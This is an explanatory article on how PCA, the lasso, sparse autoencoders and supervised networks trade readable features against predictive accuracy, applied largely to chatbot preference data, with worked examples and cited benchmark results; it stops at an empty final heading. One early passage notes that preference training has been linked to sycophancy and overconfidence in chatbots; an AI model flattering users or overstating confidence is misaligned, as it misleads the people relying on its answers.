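# How readable features trade against predictive accuracy in PCA, the lasso, sparse autoencoders and supervised networks

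## Readable features and the outcomes they predict

Researchers predicting an outcome from text, such as which of two chatbot answers a person will prefer, first turn the text into numbers. A feature is a number computed the same way for every example. Some features match an idea that can be put in a few words, such as "refuses the request", while others help the prediction but match nothing that anyone can name.

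Several methods make or choose such features. Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the original variables with uncorrelated combinations of them, ordered by how much each varies across the data. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that reconstructs its input from a few active features out of a larger set. The lasso is a regression that penalizes the sum of absolute coefficients, which sets many of them to exactly zero. A supervised network forms its features while it learns to predict the outcome. Most evidence comparing these methods comes from preference data, which are records of choices between answers, used by developers to train and judge language models. Some comes from headlines, reviews and political speeches, where the outcomes are click counts, star ratings and the speaker's party.

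### A prompt, two answers and a label

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to draft a letter to a landlord that exaggerates the damage from a leak. Response A is the letter, four paragraphs long. Response B is two sentences that decline to help with a misleading claim. An annotator reads both and picks A. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) represents this record as (p, r_A, r_B, y), where p is the prompt, r_A and r_B are the responses, and the label y is 1 when A wins and 0 when B wins. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) instead collects labels from LLM judges, large language models that receive both responses and state which is better. Both studies randomly choose which response is called A, so that the name carries no information about which response wins.

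To make a preference dataset, someone writes a prompt, one or more models (or people on a forum) write responses, and someone chooses between them. The responses limit what we can learn from the labels. If both responses complied in every pair, we couldn't learn whether people mind refusals, however many labels we collected. Movva and colleagues therefore separate a dataset's measurable preferences, the features on which the two responses differ, from its expressed preferences, the features that predict the label.

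Developers often use these labels to train a reward model, which scores responses to predict which one a person would choose. A good reward model will score the landlord letter higher than the refusal, but the score doesn't show whether the annotator liked the compliance, the length, or the layout of a proper letter. A chatbot trained on many such choices could pick up any of these. Movva and colleagues point to sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) and overconfidence as habits that earlier researchers had linked to preference training. Developers can't identify such a pattern from a score alone, but if they know that a dataset favors compliance, they can pull out the pairs where compliance and refusal differ most, check whether the refusals were prudish or correct, and change the labels if necessary.

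One could also list candidate features beforehand, such as politeness, humour and length, and test each, but this works only if the list includes the right one. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper on what sparse autoencoders are good for, distinguish acting on a known concept from discovering an unknown one. Even a familiar concept can count as unknown in this sense, since a researcher may understand what surprise is but not have guessed that it predicts clicks on headlines. Wedgwood and colleagues criticise research on LLM judges for the same limitation, as most of it tests a fixed set of biases that somebody already suspected.

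### From text to a column of numbers

An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a text, so that similar texts get similar lists. Both preference studies use OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which returns 1,536 numbers per text. Subtracting the embedding of response B from that of response A, position by position, gives the embedding difference, which describes how the two responses differ.

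In an invented example with three numbers instead of 1,536, the landlord letter has the embedding (0.31, −0.12, 0.58) and the refusal has (0.29, 0.44, 0.55). Subtracting the second from the first gives (0.02, −0.56, 0.03). Both texts concern a leak and a landlord, so the positions that reflect the subject nearly cancel, leaving mostly the contrast between complying and refusing. Swapping the labels A and B would flip every sign in the difference.

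The toy example simplifies by putting the contrast in a single position. In a real embedding, such a contrast is spread over many positions and each position contributes to many contrasts, so a person reading the 1,536 numbers learns nothing from them. The methods discussed here compute new features from the difference, in the simplest case as weighted sums of its entries, in the hope that some of these features will each track one thing.

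The output is a table with one row per pair of responses and one column per feature. Peng and colleagues define a feature as one of the numerical values that represent an input, and a concept as a quality, stated in ordinary language, that the input may or may not have. A feature need not correspond to a concept. A feature's value in a given row is its activation on that example. Signed activations are useful for comparing pairs of responses. On a feature that tracks compliance, a positive value means that A complies more than B, a negative value means that B complies more than A, and zero means that they comply equally.

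Logistic regression gets from the columns to the label. With a single feature z it has the form

Pr(y = 1) = σ(α + βz), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that the output can serve as a probability. The fitting procedure chooses the intercept α and the coefficient β to make the observed labels as probable as possible. If α is 0 and β is 1, four pairs might look like this (the numbers are again invented):

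| Pair | Activation z | Predicted chance that A wins | Label y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A writes the landlord letter, B refuses | 1.39 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Both comply | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| A complies in part, B in full | −0.41 | 0.40 | 1 |
| A refuses, B complies | −1.39 | 0.20 | 0 |

Each extra unit of z multiplies the odds that A wins by e^β, here about 2.7, so the size of β shows how much the feature matters. Each additional feature adds one term to the sum inside the brackets.

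The regression can also include variables that a researcher wants to hold constant. The landlord letter is far longer than the refusal, and people in many datasets favour long answers, so a compliance feature's coefficient might reflect length alone. Movva and colleagues therefore add the difference in word count to the regression. They caution that a coefficient still describes a correlation with the annotators' choices, which the feature may not have caused. The correlation matters to anyone training a model on those labels, because the model can learn it whether or not it is causal.

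### Measuring the prediction

The usual measure of how well such a regression predicts is the AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A positive example is one with label 1, which here means that response A won. The table has two positives, with scores 0.8 and 0.4, and two negatives, with scores 0.5 and 0.2. That makes four ways to match a positive with a negative:

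- 0.8 against 0.5: right order
- 0.8 against 0.2: right order
- 0.4 against 0.5: wrong order
- 0.4 against 0.2: right order

Each match compares two examples, and each example is itself a pair of responses. Three of the four matches are right, so the AUC is 0.75. A tie would count as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of positives that a cutoff catches against the share of negatives it wrongly lets through, for every possible cutoff. The area beneath it equals the chance just computed. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all four would leave it at 0.75. Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, can change because it depends on which scores exceed a chosen cutoff. If the regression predicts a win for A whenever the score exceeds 0.45, it gets two of the four examples right;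 with a cutoff of 0.6, it gets three right.

Researchers compute the AUC on held-out examples because a regression with many features can overfit its training data. Wedgwood and colleagues fit on 80% of their pairs and report the AUC on the remaining 20%. Their regression uses every feature that a method produced, including those for which no description held up. The AUC therefore measures how well all the features predict together, and it can be high even if few of them mean anything to a reader.

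Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the raw AUC makes weak predictors look better than they are. Subtracting 0.5 gives the gain over chance. If one set of features reaches an AUC of 0.60 and another reaches 0.65, the second AUC is only 8% larger, but its gain over chance is 50% larger (0.15 compared with 0.10). Similarly, if readable features reach 0.65 and a reward model reaches 0.75, the readable features have 87% of the reward model's AUC but 60% of its gain over chance.

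The second percentage is more informative for preference data. People disagree with each other and with themselves, so no predictor gets near an AUC of 1, and methods compete within a narrow range. Movva and colleagues train a reward model partly to find the top of that range, and they report their features' performance as a share of the reward model's gain over chance. Such ratios can mislead when the AUCs are close to 0.5. A move from 0.51 to 0.53 triples the gain over chance but could be luck on a small test set, so the percentage is of little use without the two AUCs used to calculate it.

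### Extracting, selecting and naming

People speak loosely of "finding interpretable features", and the phrase covers three jobs.

Extracting features means computing new columns, as PCA and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do. Much SAE research applies them to the internal activations of language models. Wedgwood and colleagues credit *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) with the move to text embeddings, and the preference studies build on that move.

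The lasso selects which columns to keep by giving the others a coefficient of zero. It doesn't change what the columns contain, so a muddled feature that it keeps is still muddled.

Naming a column means attaching a description to it. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), which applies SAEs to text for economics research, points out that an SAE measures concepts without describing them. A language model usually writes the description after reading examples where the feature's value is high, often alongside others where it is low or zero. For the compliance column, it might write "carries out the request instead of refusing". A feature counts as readable when its description passes a test on held-out examples, which were not used to write it. In the usual test, a second language model marks which examples the description applies to, and its marks must match the feature's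 activations better than chance.

*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) applies an SAE, then selects features, then describes them, and notes that any statistical model, such as the lasso, can do the selection. Movva and colleagues instead name their features first, drop those whose descriptions fail, and then test which of the rest predict the label. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* does not select features by outcome, because it uses them to describe the texts.

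When a method produces few readable features, it helps to check extraction, selection and description separately, because a fault in each needs a different remedy. The extraction may have mixed several ideas into each column, the selection may have dropped clear columns that did not predict the outcome, or the language model may have written poor descriptions of coherent columns.

### With the labels or without them

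Extraction is unsupervised when it uses only the texts. PCA and SAEs can process embedding differences without knowing which response won. If some responses refuse and others comply, a column for compliance may emerge even if no annotator cared about refusals. So may a column for something that affects no one's preference, such as whether the answer gives distances in miles. Labels are used afterwards to find which columns predict the outcome. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses this approach to distinguish machine-written text from human writing. It starts with SAE features, then searches for those that are active mostly on one class.

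Supervised extraction uses the labels from the start. It trains a network to predict the preference, then takes the numbers in one of the network's inner layers as features. Training rewards that layer only for holding information that helps the prediction, so the miles column would tend to disappear. Training also doesn't push the network to keep separate ideas in separate numbers. If annotators like both compliance and long answers, a single number that blends the two may predict their preference as well as two separate numbers would.

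A method's name does not show whether features were extracted with or without labels. Wedgwood and colleagues run both PCA and SAEs on embedding differences, which is unsupervised, and on the inner layer of a network they had trained on the labels, which is supervised. The lasso needs labels, but in their set-up it only selects among columns that an SAE has already extracted from the texts alone, so the labels affect which columns remain but not what any column contains.

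## Principal component analysis

Karl Pearson formulated PCA in 1901, and Harold Hotelling later reinvented it. When PCA is applied to embedding differences, the input is a table with n rows, one per pair of responses, and 1,536 columns.

### Computing the components

PCA first centres the data by subtracting each column's average from every entry in that column. This changes little if researchers decide at random which response is called A, because the averages are already close to zero. But if they always subtract the rejected response from the chosen one, the averages reflect the typical preference, and centring removes it.

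The second step is to compute the covariance matrix S = XᵀX / n, where X is the centred table. S has 1,536 rows and 1,536 columns. Its diagonal holds the variance of each column of X, and each other entry measures how much two columns rise and fall together.

The third step is to find the directions along which the data vary most. A direction is a list v of 1,536 weights, or loadings, whose squares sum to 1. Multiplying X by v gives one number per pair of responses, and the variance of those numbers is vᵀSv. The v that makes this variance largest satisfies

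Sv = λv.

A vector with this property is an eigenvector of S, and λ is its eigenvalue. Multiplying both sides by vᵀ gives vᵀSv = λ, so the eigenvalue is the variance along that direction. The first component is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Each later component has the largest variance of all directions at right angles to the earlier ones.

The fourth step is to project the data by multiplying X by the loadings, which gives one new column per component. The new columns are uncorrelated, and their variances add up to the same total as those of the columns of X.

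Many users keep only the first r components. In *Supervised PCA*, Ritchie, Balzano and colleagues (2020) write this as choosing a matrix L of r orthogonal loading vectors to minimize the reconstruction error ‖X − XLLᵀ‖². This also maximizes the variance kept, because the variance kept and the reconstruction error add up to the total variance. No other r weighted sums of the columns of X allow a better linear reconstruction.

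### Two attributes, two components

Suppose that pairs of responses differ in only two ways: refusal (how much more A refuses than B) and formatting (how many more headings and bullet points A has). Each has variance 1, and their correlation is 0.3. The covariance matrix then has 1 in both diagonal places and 0.3 in the other two. Multiplying it by (1, 1) gives (1.3, 1.3), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (0.7, −0.7). The eigenvectors are therefore the sum and the difference of the two attributes, with eigenvalues 1.3 and 0.7. Dividing by √2 makes the squared loadings sum to 1:

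c₁ = (refusal + formatting) / √2 and c₂ = (refusal − formatting) / √2.

Let the log-odds that A wins (the sum inside σ in the logistic regression) be −refusal + 0.5 × formatting, so annotators dislike refusals and mildly like formatting. Three pairs might look like this:

| Pair | Refusal | Formatting | c₁ | c₂ | Log-odds that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A refuses, same layout | 2 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | −2.0 |
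| Both comply, A has far more formatting | 0 | 2 | 1.41 | −1.41 | 1.0 |
| A refuses in part and has somewhat more formatting | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.00 | −0.5 |

All three pairs have the same activation on the first component. A language model asked to describe this component from its highest-activating examples would be given refusals, elaborate formatting and blends of the two, and no short phrase fits them all. The second component is no easier to read, because a high value can mean more refusal or less formatting.

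A weaker correlation wouldn't help, because when the variances are equal, any positive correlation, even 0.01, gives the same two components. If refusal had variance 4 and the correlation stayed at 0.3, the first component would be 0.98 × refusal + 0.19 × formatting, and a reader could fairly call it refusal. But PCA can't return exactly refusal and formatting while the two are correlated, because principal components are always uncorrelated.

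None of this hurts the prediction. Substituting the components into the log-odds gives −0.35c₁ − 1.06c₂, which reproduces the last column of the table up to rounding. In general, if V is the square matrix of all the loadings, then Xβ = (XV)(Vᵀβ), so any coefficients β on the original columns have an exact counterpart Vᵀβ on the components. PCA with every component kept is only a rotation of the axes. Logistic regression therefore fits the same probabilities and reaches the same AUC either way. (A lasso penalty would break the tie, because rotating the axes changes the sum of absolute coefficients, here from 1.5 to 1.41.)

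### What the small components may hold

The guarantee ends when someone drops components. In the example, the first component accounts for 65% of the variance in the attributes but only 17% of the variance in the log-odds. The second accounts for the other 83%. A regression on the first component alone would give all three pairs in the table the same prediction. PCA ranks directions by how much responses differ along them, but annotators may care most about a direction along which they differ little.

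Ritchie and colleagues measured this loss on ordinary numerical datasets. On Ionosphere, a two-class problem with 34 variables, a classifier that used the first two principal components got 40% of the test cases wrong. When they instead chose the number of components by cross-validation, which compares the options on held-back parts of the training data, the error fell to 14.6%, so the later components held much of the useful information.

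Their remedy, least squares PCA (LSPCA), adds the outcome Y to the objective. It chooses the loadings L and the regression coefficients β together to minimize

‖Y − XLβ‖² + λ‖X − XLLᵀ‖².

The first term is the prediction error and the second is PCA's reconstruction error. The user sets the weight λ, which is unrelated to the eigenvalues. A very large λ gives ordinary PCA, while a λ near zero gives a regression that ignores how much of X the components describe. On the Residential dataset, with 372 cases and 103 variables, regression on two principal components had a mean squared error of 1.115 (standard error 0.46), against 0.070 (standard error 0.04) for two LSPCA components. The gap is large even though the PCA figure is imprecise. When cross-validation chose the number of components, the errors were 0.430 for PCA and 0.060 for LSPCA. The gain was much smaller on a music dataset, where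 two components gave an error of 1.930 with PCA and 1.632 with LSPCA.

Ritchie and colleagues used brain scans of 863 people to predict a score called General Executive from 34,716 correlations between brain areas. The first three components were much the same under PCA and LSPCA. Adding the fourth raised the correlation between predicted and actual scores from 0.11 to 0.33 with LSPCA, but only to 0.13 with PCA. Four LSPCA components predicted at least as well as 100 principal components. However, the fourth LSPCA component, which was the most predictive, was also one of the hardest to interpret because it didn't follow the known map of brain networks, as several of the principal components did.

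The authors still argue that the reconstruction term can make features more readable. They trained a version for classification on handwritten ones and sevens, and its two dimensions tracked the slant of the digit and the length of its horizontal stroke. A competing method that separates the classes without trying to explain variance produced a dimension with no apparent meaning. These interpretations are the authors' reading of their plots, and digits are easier to inspect than embeddings.

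LSPCA also doesn't solve the mixing problem. Its objective depends only on the space the components span, so rotating L and adjusting β to match gives an equally good solution. If that space contained refusal and formatting axes, the objective would score them the same as their sum and difference.

### Choosing better axes

Varimax, which Henry Kaiser introduced in 1958, keeps the space and rotates the axes within it. It looks for simple structure, in which each component has a few large loadings and the rest near zero. With p original columns and ℓᵢⱼ as the loading of column i on component j, it maximizes

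Σⱼ [ (1/p) Σᵢ ℓᵢⱼ⁴ − ((1/p) Σᵢ ℓᵢⱼ²)² ],

which is the variance of the squared loadings, added up over components. In the refusal example every squared loading is 0.5, so the criterion is zero. A turn of 45 degrees changes the loadings to (1, 0) and (0, 1) and raises the criterion to its maximum of 0.5. The components are now refusal and formatting. They are correlated again, and they no longer come in order of variance, but a regression on them predicts as well as before.

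Varimax succeeds here because the original columns had names. The positions of an embedding have no names, so a component that depends on only five of them is no easier to read than one that depends on all 1,536. Some evidence for this comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), which found that individual positions in the residual stream, the list of numbers that a language model passes from layer to layer, were no more readable than random directions.

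Sparse PCA has the same limitation. It forces most loadings to be exactly zero, either by allowing each component at most r non-zero loadings or by applying a lasso penalty to the loadings. Magdon-Ismail and Boutsidis (2015), in *Optimal Sparse Linear Auto-Encoders and Sparse PCA*, recommend it where the original variables mean something, such as genes or financial assets. For k components whose reconstruction error exceeds PCA's by at most a fraction ε, their basic algorithm needs about 5k + 5k/ε of the original variables, and they prove that some datasets require at least k/ε. Ten components within 10% of PCA's error would take about 550 variables with that algorithm, and at least 100 in the worst case with any algorithm. Sparse components also cannot be both uncorrelated and at right angles to each other.

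Allerbo and Jörnsten (2021) point out in *Non-linear, Sparse Dimensionality Reduction via Path Lasso Penalized Autoencoders* that "sparse" has two meanings. If the features are Z = XW, for data X and weights W, sparse PCA puts zeros in W, so each feature depends on few original columns, while a sparse autoencoder puts zeros in Z, so each example activates few features. For embeddings, zeros in Z are more useful, because people interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it, and a feature that is zero on most texts leaves fewer texts to explain.

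Independent component analysis (ICA) also works from the activations. The sum of independent quantities tends to be closer to a bell curve than the quantities themselves, so ICA searches for the directions along which the activations look least like a bell curve, assuming these are the unmixed sources. Refusal would be a good candidate if most pairs contained no refusal and a few contained an outright refusal, since its activations would then pile up at zero with a long tail. The method fails if the sources are themselves bell-shaped, because every rotation of them then looks alike. The usual version also requires uncorrelated components, so if refusal and formatting had a correlation of 0.3, ICA could only approximate them. Like PCA, it can't return more components than the data have columns, although texts may differ in more ways than that.

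### Readability scores for principal components

In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues compared these directions in small language models from the Pythia family. They recorded where a feature was active in fragments of web text. GPT-4 wrote a description of the feature from five of the fragments where it was most active. GPT-3.5 used the description to predict the feature's activation on each token (a word or piece of a word) in other fragments, half with high activation and half chosen at random. The feature's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

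The researchers scored 150 features per method in each layer. In the early layers, sparse autoencoder features scored well above principal components, random directions and the individual coordinates of the model's activations. This lead shrank with depth. ICA, the best of the alternatives, matched the sparse autoencoder by layer 4, and in the final layer the sparse autoencoder had hardly any advantage left. The scores were also modest in absolute terms. The first five sparse autoencoder features in one layer scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The researchers suggest that the test could account for part of the decline, because late-layer features may be easier to explain by their effect on the model's output, and this information was not given to GPT-4.

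PCA's ranking below ICA fits the mixing argument. Unlike PCA, ICA selects for features with long-tailed activations. Cunningham and colleagues found that such features tended to get better descriptions, though the correlations were weak (0.15 to 0.24).

The models tested in 2023 and the models that described their features are now old, and the test has changed. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) have a language model predict which passages activate a feature, and the score is the share it gets right. They apply this test to more than 200 sparse autoencoders and warn that the scores often fail to distinguish one design from another. They also report that simpler baselines beat sparse autoencoders on several of the benchmark's tasks, so the lead sparse autoencoders had in 2023 doesn't carry over to every use.

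In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) edited the internal activations of Llama2-7B to test whether changing a feature alters one attribute without disturbing others, which a description score can't show. For a prompt about which continent Paris is in, they replaced the "continent" features with their values for Tokyo. The model should then answer Asia, but with the same edit it should still answer French when asked what people in Paris speak. The score averages how often the intended attribute changes and how often the others stay the same.

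The researchers computed the principal components of the activations, then trained a linear classifier with a lasso-type penalty to pick the components that predicted each attribute. They chose sparse autoencoder features in the same way. Multi-task distributed alignment search (MDAS), which performed best, instead learned its directions from examples of the answers the model should give after each edit.

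| Method | Score on new entities (%) | Score on new prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole representation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| MDAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

PCA did no better than replacing everything, which makes no attempt to separate attributes. The classifier that picked the components may partly explain this, but the sparse autoencoder had the same kind of classifier and scored eight or nine points higher. Sparse autoencoders have since scored higher still, such as the 0.717 on Gemma-2-2B in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026). That score can't be compared with PCA's 39% because it comes from Karvonen and colleagues' version of the test, which trains the selection of features on the edits themselves.

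## Sparse autoencoders

Unlike PCA and ICA, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can have more features than the data have columns, and its features can be correlated. But it can use only a few of them on each example.

### Encoding and decoding

An SAE has two layers. The encoder turns the input into feature activations, and the decoder rebuilds the input from them. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, train SAEs on text embeddings. If e is an embedding of 1,536 numbers and M is the number of features, the encoder first computes a score for every feature:

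u = W_enc(e − b_pre) + b_enc.

Each of the M rows of W_enc is a direction, and the score measures how far the embedding points that way, after shifts by the learned constants b_pre and b_enc. The next step, TopK, keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. A function called ReLU then replaces any remaining negative number with zero:

z = ReLU(TopK(u)).

The decoder adds up one column of W_dec per active feature, weighted by its activation:

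ê = W_dec z + b_dec.

Training adjusts all of these weights to make the squared reconstruction error ‖e − ê‖² as small as possible on average.

Suppose M is 6, k is 2 and the scores are (2.1, 0.3, −1.7, 0.9, 0.1, −0.2). TopK keeps 2.1 and 0.9, so ê is 2.1 times the first column plus 0.9 times the fourth, plus b_dec. Everything else in the embedding counts as error. The result differs from PCA only because of the steps between the layers. Peng and colleagues note that if both layers were linear, no autoencoder could beat PCA's reconstruction error.

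TopK has a side effect. Training changes a weight only if that weight affects the error, and a feature that never makes the top k affects nothing. It gets no correction and stays silent for good. Movva, Peng and colleagues therefore add an auxiliary loss against such "dead" features. In its usual form, this loss takes the part of the input that the active features missed, r = e − ê, and has the highest-scoring dead features produce their own reconstruction r̂ of it. The training loss becomes

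‖e − ê‖² + α‖r − r̂‖²,

where α is a small weight. The dead features now receive corrections that pull them towards whatever the others miss, until some score high enough to become active.

### BatchTopK and the Matryoshka loss

TopK gives every example the same number of active features, but some pairs of responses differ in more ways than others. In their study of human feedback, Movva and colleagues use BatchTopK, which ranks the activations across a whole batch and keeps the B × K largest for a batch of B pairs. With 100 pairs and K = 4, it keeps 400 activations. A pair whose responses differ in many ways might have nine of them, and a pair of near-identical responses only one. After training, a learned threshold replaces the ranking, so a pair's features no longer depend on which other pairs are in its batch.

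These SAEs have only 32 features, whereas SAEs trained on the internal activations of language models often have tens of thousands. Movva and colleagues found that pairs of responses differ in so few ways that 32 features are enough.

They also use a Matryoshka loss, named after Russian nesting dolls, which makes the first few features work without the others. For 32 features with a prefix of 8, the loss is

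L = L₈ + L₃₂, where L_q = ‖e − ê_q‖²

and ê_q is the reconstruction from the first q features alone. If the first 8 features leave an error of 0.7 and all 32 leave 0.5, the loss is 1.2. The first 8 count in both terms, so training pushes them towards broad differences that recur in many pairs. The other 24 can specialize.

### Signed activations for pairs of responses

The ReLU step is a problem when the input is an embedding difference, because it turns negative activations into zeros. A zero on a compliance feature could mean that B complies more or that the responses don't differ in compliance. Movva and colleagues found that SAEs with ReLU learn redundant pairs of features, one for "more in A" and one for "more in B". When they removed the ReLU step, a single feature covered both directions.

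*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) explains why ReLU forces the duplication. A feature's activation multiplies its column of the decoder. Because ReLU prevents negative activations, the feature can push the reconstruction in only one direction along that column, and a second feature with the opposite column is needed to push it the other way. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls this workaround sign splitting.

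Zhu and colleagues also show that sparsity doesn't require non-negative activations. They start from sparse coding, the problem of finding the activations z that minimize

½‖x − (Dz + b)‖² + λR(z),

where x is the input, D is the decoder matrix, b is a constant vector and R is a penalty that favours zeros. One step of a standard algorithm for this problem, starting from z = 0, has the form of an SAE encoder, and the choice of R determines the function applied to the scores. A rule that at most k activations may be non-zero, and none negative, gives TopK. Dropping the ban on negative values gives AbsTopK, which keeps the k scores that are largest in absolute value. In the example with six features, AbsTopK would keep 2.1 and −1.7.

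It's unclear whether signed features help on ordinary language-model activations. Zhu and colleagues tested four models and found that AbsTopK had a lower reconstruction error than TopK at most levels of sparsity. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found the opposite on the language model Pythia-160M and the vision model DINOv2, and suggested that differences in training may explain the conflict.

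The case for signed features is stronger with embedding differences, because response A is chosen at random and each contrast is equally likely to appear in either direction. An SAE with 32 non-negative features might therefore use two features per contrast and describe only 16 contrasts. A regression on those features would also have to estimate each effect twice, each time from about half of the relevant pairs.

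### Why sparsity favours features with names

In the earlier example with refusal and formatting, PCA returned their sum and difference, although the original attributes would have reconstructed the data equally well. A limit on active features breaks this tie. Suppose the two attributes lie at right angles in the embedding and the SAE may use one feature per pair. The squared errors for three pairs are:

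| Pair | Refusal | Formatting | Error with one feature per attribute | Error with sum and difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differs only in refusal | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Differs only in formatting | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Differs in both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, the sum and the difference both have an activation of 1.41. Keeping only the sum rebuilds the pair as (1, 1) instead of (2, 0), with a squared error of 1 + 1 = 2. If 90% of pairs are like the first two rows and 10% are like the third, the average error is 0.1 with one feature per attribute and 1.8 with the sum and difference. Training will therefore favour the original attributes, which are also the ones a person can name.

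The argument assumes that each pair differs in only a few of the possible attributes, and that each attribute adds its own direction to the embedding in proportion to its strength. If fewer than a third of the pairs in this example differed in a single attribute, the sum and difference would have the lower error. In real data, length and tone may violate the first assumption, since almost any two responses differ in them. Attributes that nearly always occur together are also a problem. If every refusal contains an apology, the sparsest code uses one feature for both, and we can't tell from the data which of them annotators dislike.

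Extra features can also make the result worse. With three features available, the SAE could give the combination in the last row its own feature and bring every error in the table to zero, but the refusal feature would then fail to activate on some refusals. A similar problem, called feature absorption, happens when one concept includes another. If algebra texts activate both a "maths" feature and an "algebra" feature, the SAE can use one fewer active feature by building the maths direction into the algebra feature and leaving the maths feature at zero on those texts. The maths feature then means "maths, except algebra", although the texts that activate it still look like ordinary maths. The Matryoshka loss discourages this when the broad feature is in the prefix and the narrow one isn't, because the prefix must reconstruct algebra texts without the algebra feature.

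### Checks against known features and random weights

Even if the assumption holds, training may not find the right features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each example by adding about 20 of them with random strengths. They then trained SAEs with 3,200 features, of which about 20 could be active at once.

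When all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU (which zeroes scores below a learned threshold) recovered almost none, and BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200. Yet these three methods explained about 67% of the variance, which many researchers would take as a sign of success. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the other methods 7–9%, mainly the most common directions.

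Movva and colleagues' SAEs combine BatchTopK with a Matryoshka loss, so these failures are relevant to them. But 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions are much more crowded than 32 features in 1,536 dimensions, and crowding makes directions hard to tell apart. Still, the experiment shows that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee correct features.

Korznikov and colleagues then compared normal SAEs with SAEs whose training was restricted, all with 73,728 features, on the language model Gemma-2-2B. One restricted version had its decoder frozen at its random starting weights, and another had its encoder frozen. In a "soft-frozen" version, each decoder column could move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point had to stay at 0.8 or above. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The table gives the variance explained by JumpReLU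 SAEs and the score of BatchTopK SAEs on the RAVEL editing test, which checks whether changing a city's continent leaves its language unchanged.

| Version | Variance explained | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

They also used GPT-4o-mini to score descriptions of 200 features per version, with the same kind of test as SAEBench. Accuracy was 0.90 for fully trained BatchTopK features and 0.88 for soft-frozen ones. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

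Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the standard tests can't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. That criticism is fair, but the soft-frozen SAE is far from random. Each column can turn up to 37 degrees from its starting direction, enough to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a target that started at right angles to it. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The versions with truly frozen weights did much worse on reconstruction and editing.

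The frozen SAEs came close to the fully trained one on a test that picks the single feature that best separates texts with a concept from texts without it. In one setting, the frozen-decoder SAE matched the fully trained one at 0.70 accuracy, and the frozen-encoder SAE reached 0.65, where guessing gives 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the number of features, since some of 73,728 will track almost any concept by chance. Such chance matches are much less likely in a set of 32 features.

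Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that SAEs can produce interpretable features from a language model with random, untrained weights. The readable patterns may therefore come from the text itself rather than from anything the model learned. This is a problem for anyone using SAEs to study the model, but it matters less to someone who only wants to describe the texts.

Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learn different features. Average scores can hide this, since two SAEs may explain the same share of the variance with different features. This instability is expected because many sets of directions can reconstruct the same data about equally well. A researcher who finds a surprising feature should retrain with several seeds to see whether it reappears.

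### Texts that a feature misses

People name a feature by reading texts that activate it, so they may not notice similar texts that don't. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often similar texts fail to activate a feature. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activated it and asked for 10 new passages of the same kind. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it.

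They sampled 10,000 features from an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. They dropped features that were too rare or that stopped responding when they shortened the passages, which left 2,061. Of these, 1,347 had descriptions that scored at least 0.9 on the usual prediction test. Among these well-described features, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. The 82 are only 6% of the well-described features, though the researchers call them "many". The true share may be higher, since the filter removed four-fifths of the sample and may have favoured simple features.

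Human raters who didn't know where each passage came from judged 79% of the missed passages indistinguishable from the activating passages. They said the same of 83% of real activating passages.

Average sensitivity was lower in larger SAEs. It was 0.92–0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85–0.87 for those with about a million. Tian and colleagues also compared seven SAE designs, including Matryoshka SAEs, at smaller sizes and found that sensitivity fell with size in all seven.

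Low sensitivity hurts prediction because the feature is zero on some examples that contain its concept, and a regression treats those examples as if the concept were absent. Tests of feature descriptions can miss this problem. Movva and colleagues test each description only on 300 pairs where the feature is nonzero, so they can't detect pairs that fit the description but don't activate the feature.

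### Predicting known concepts

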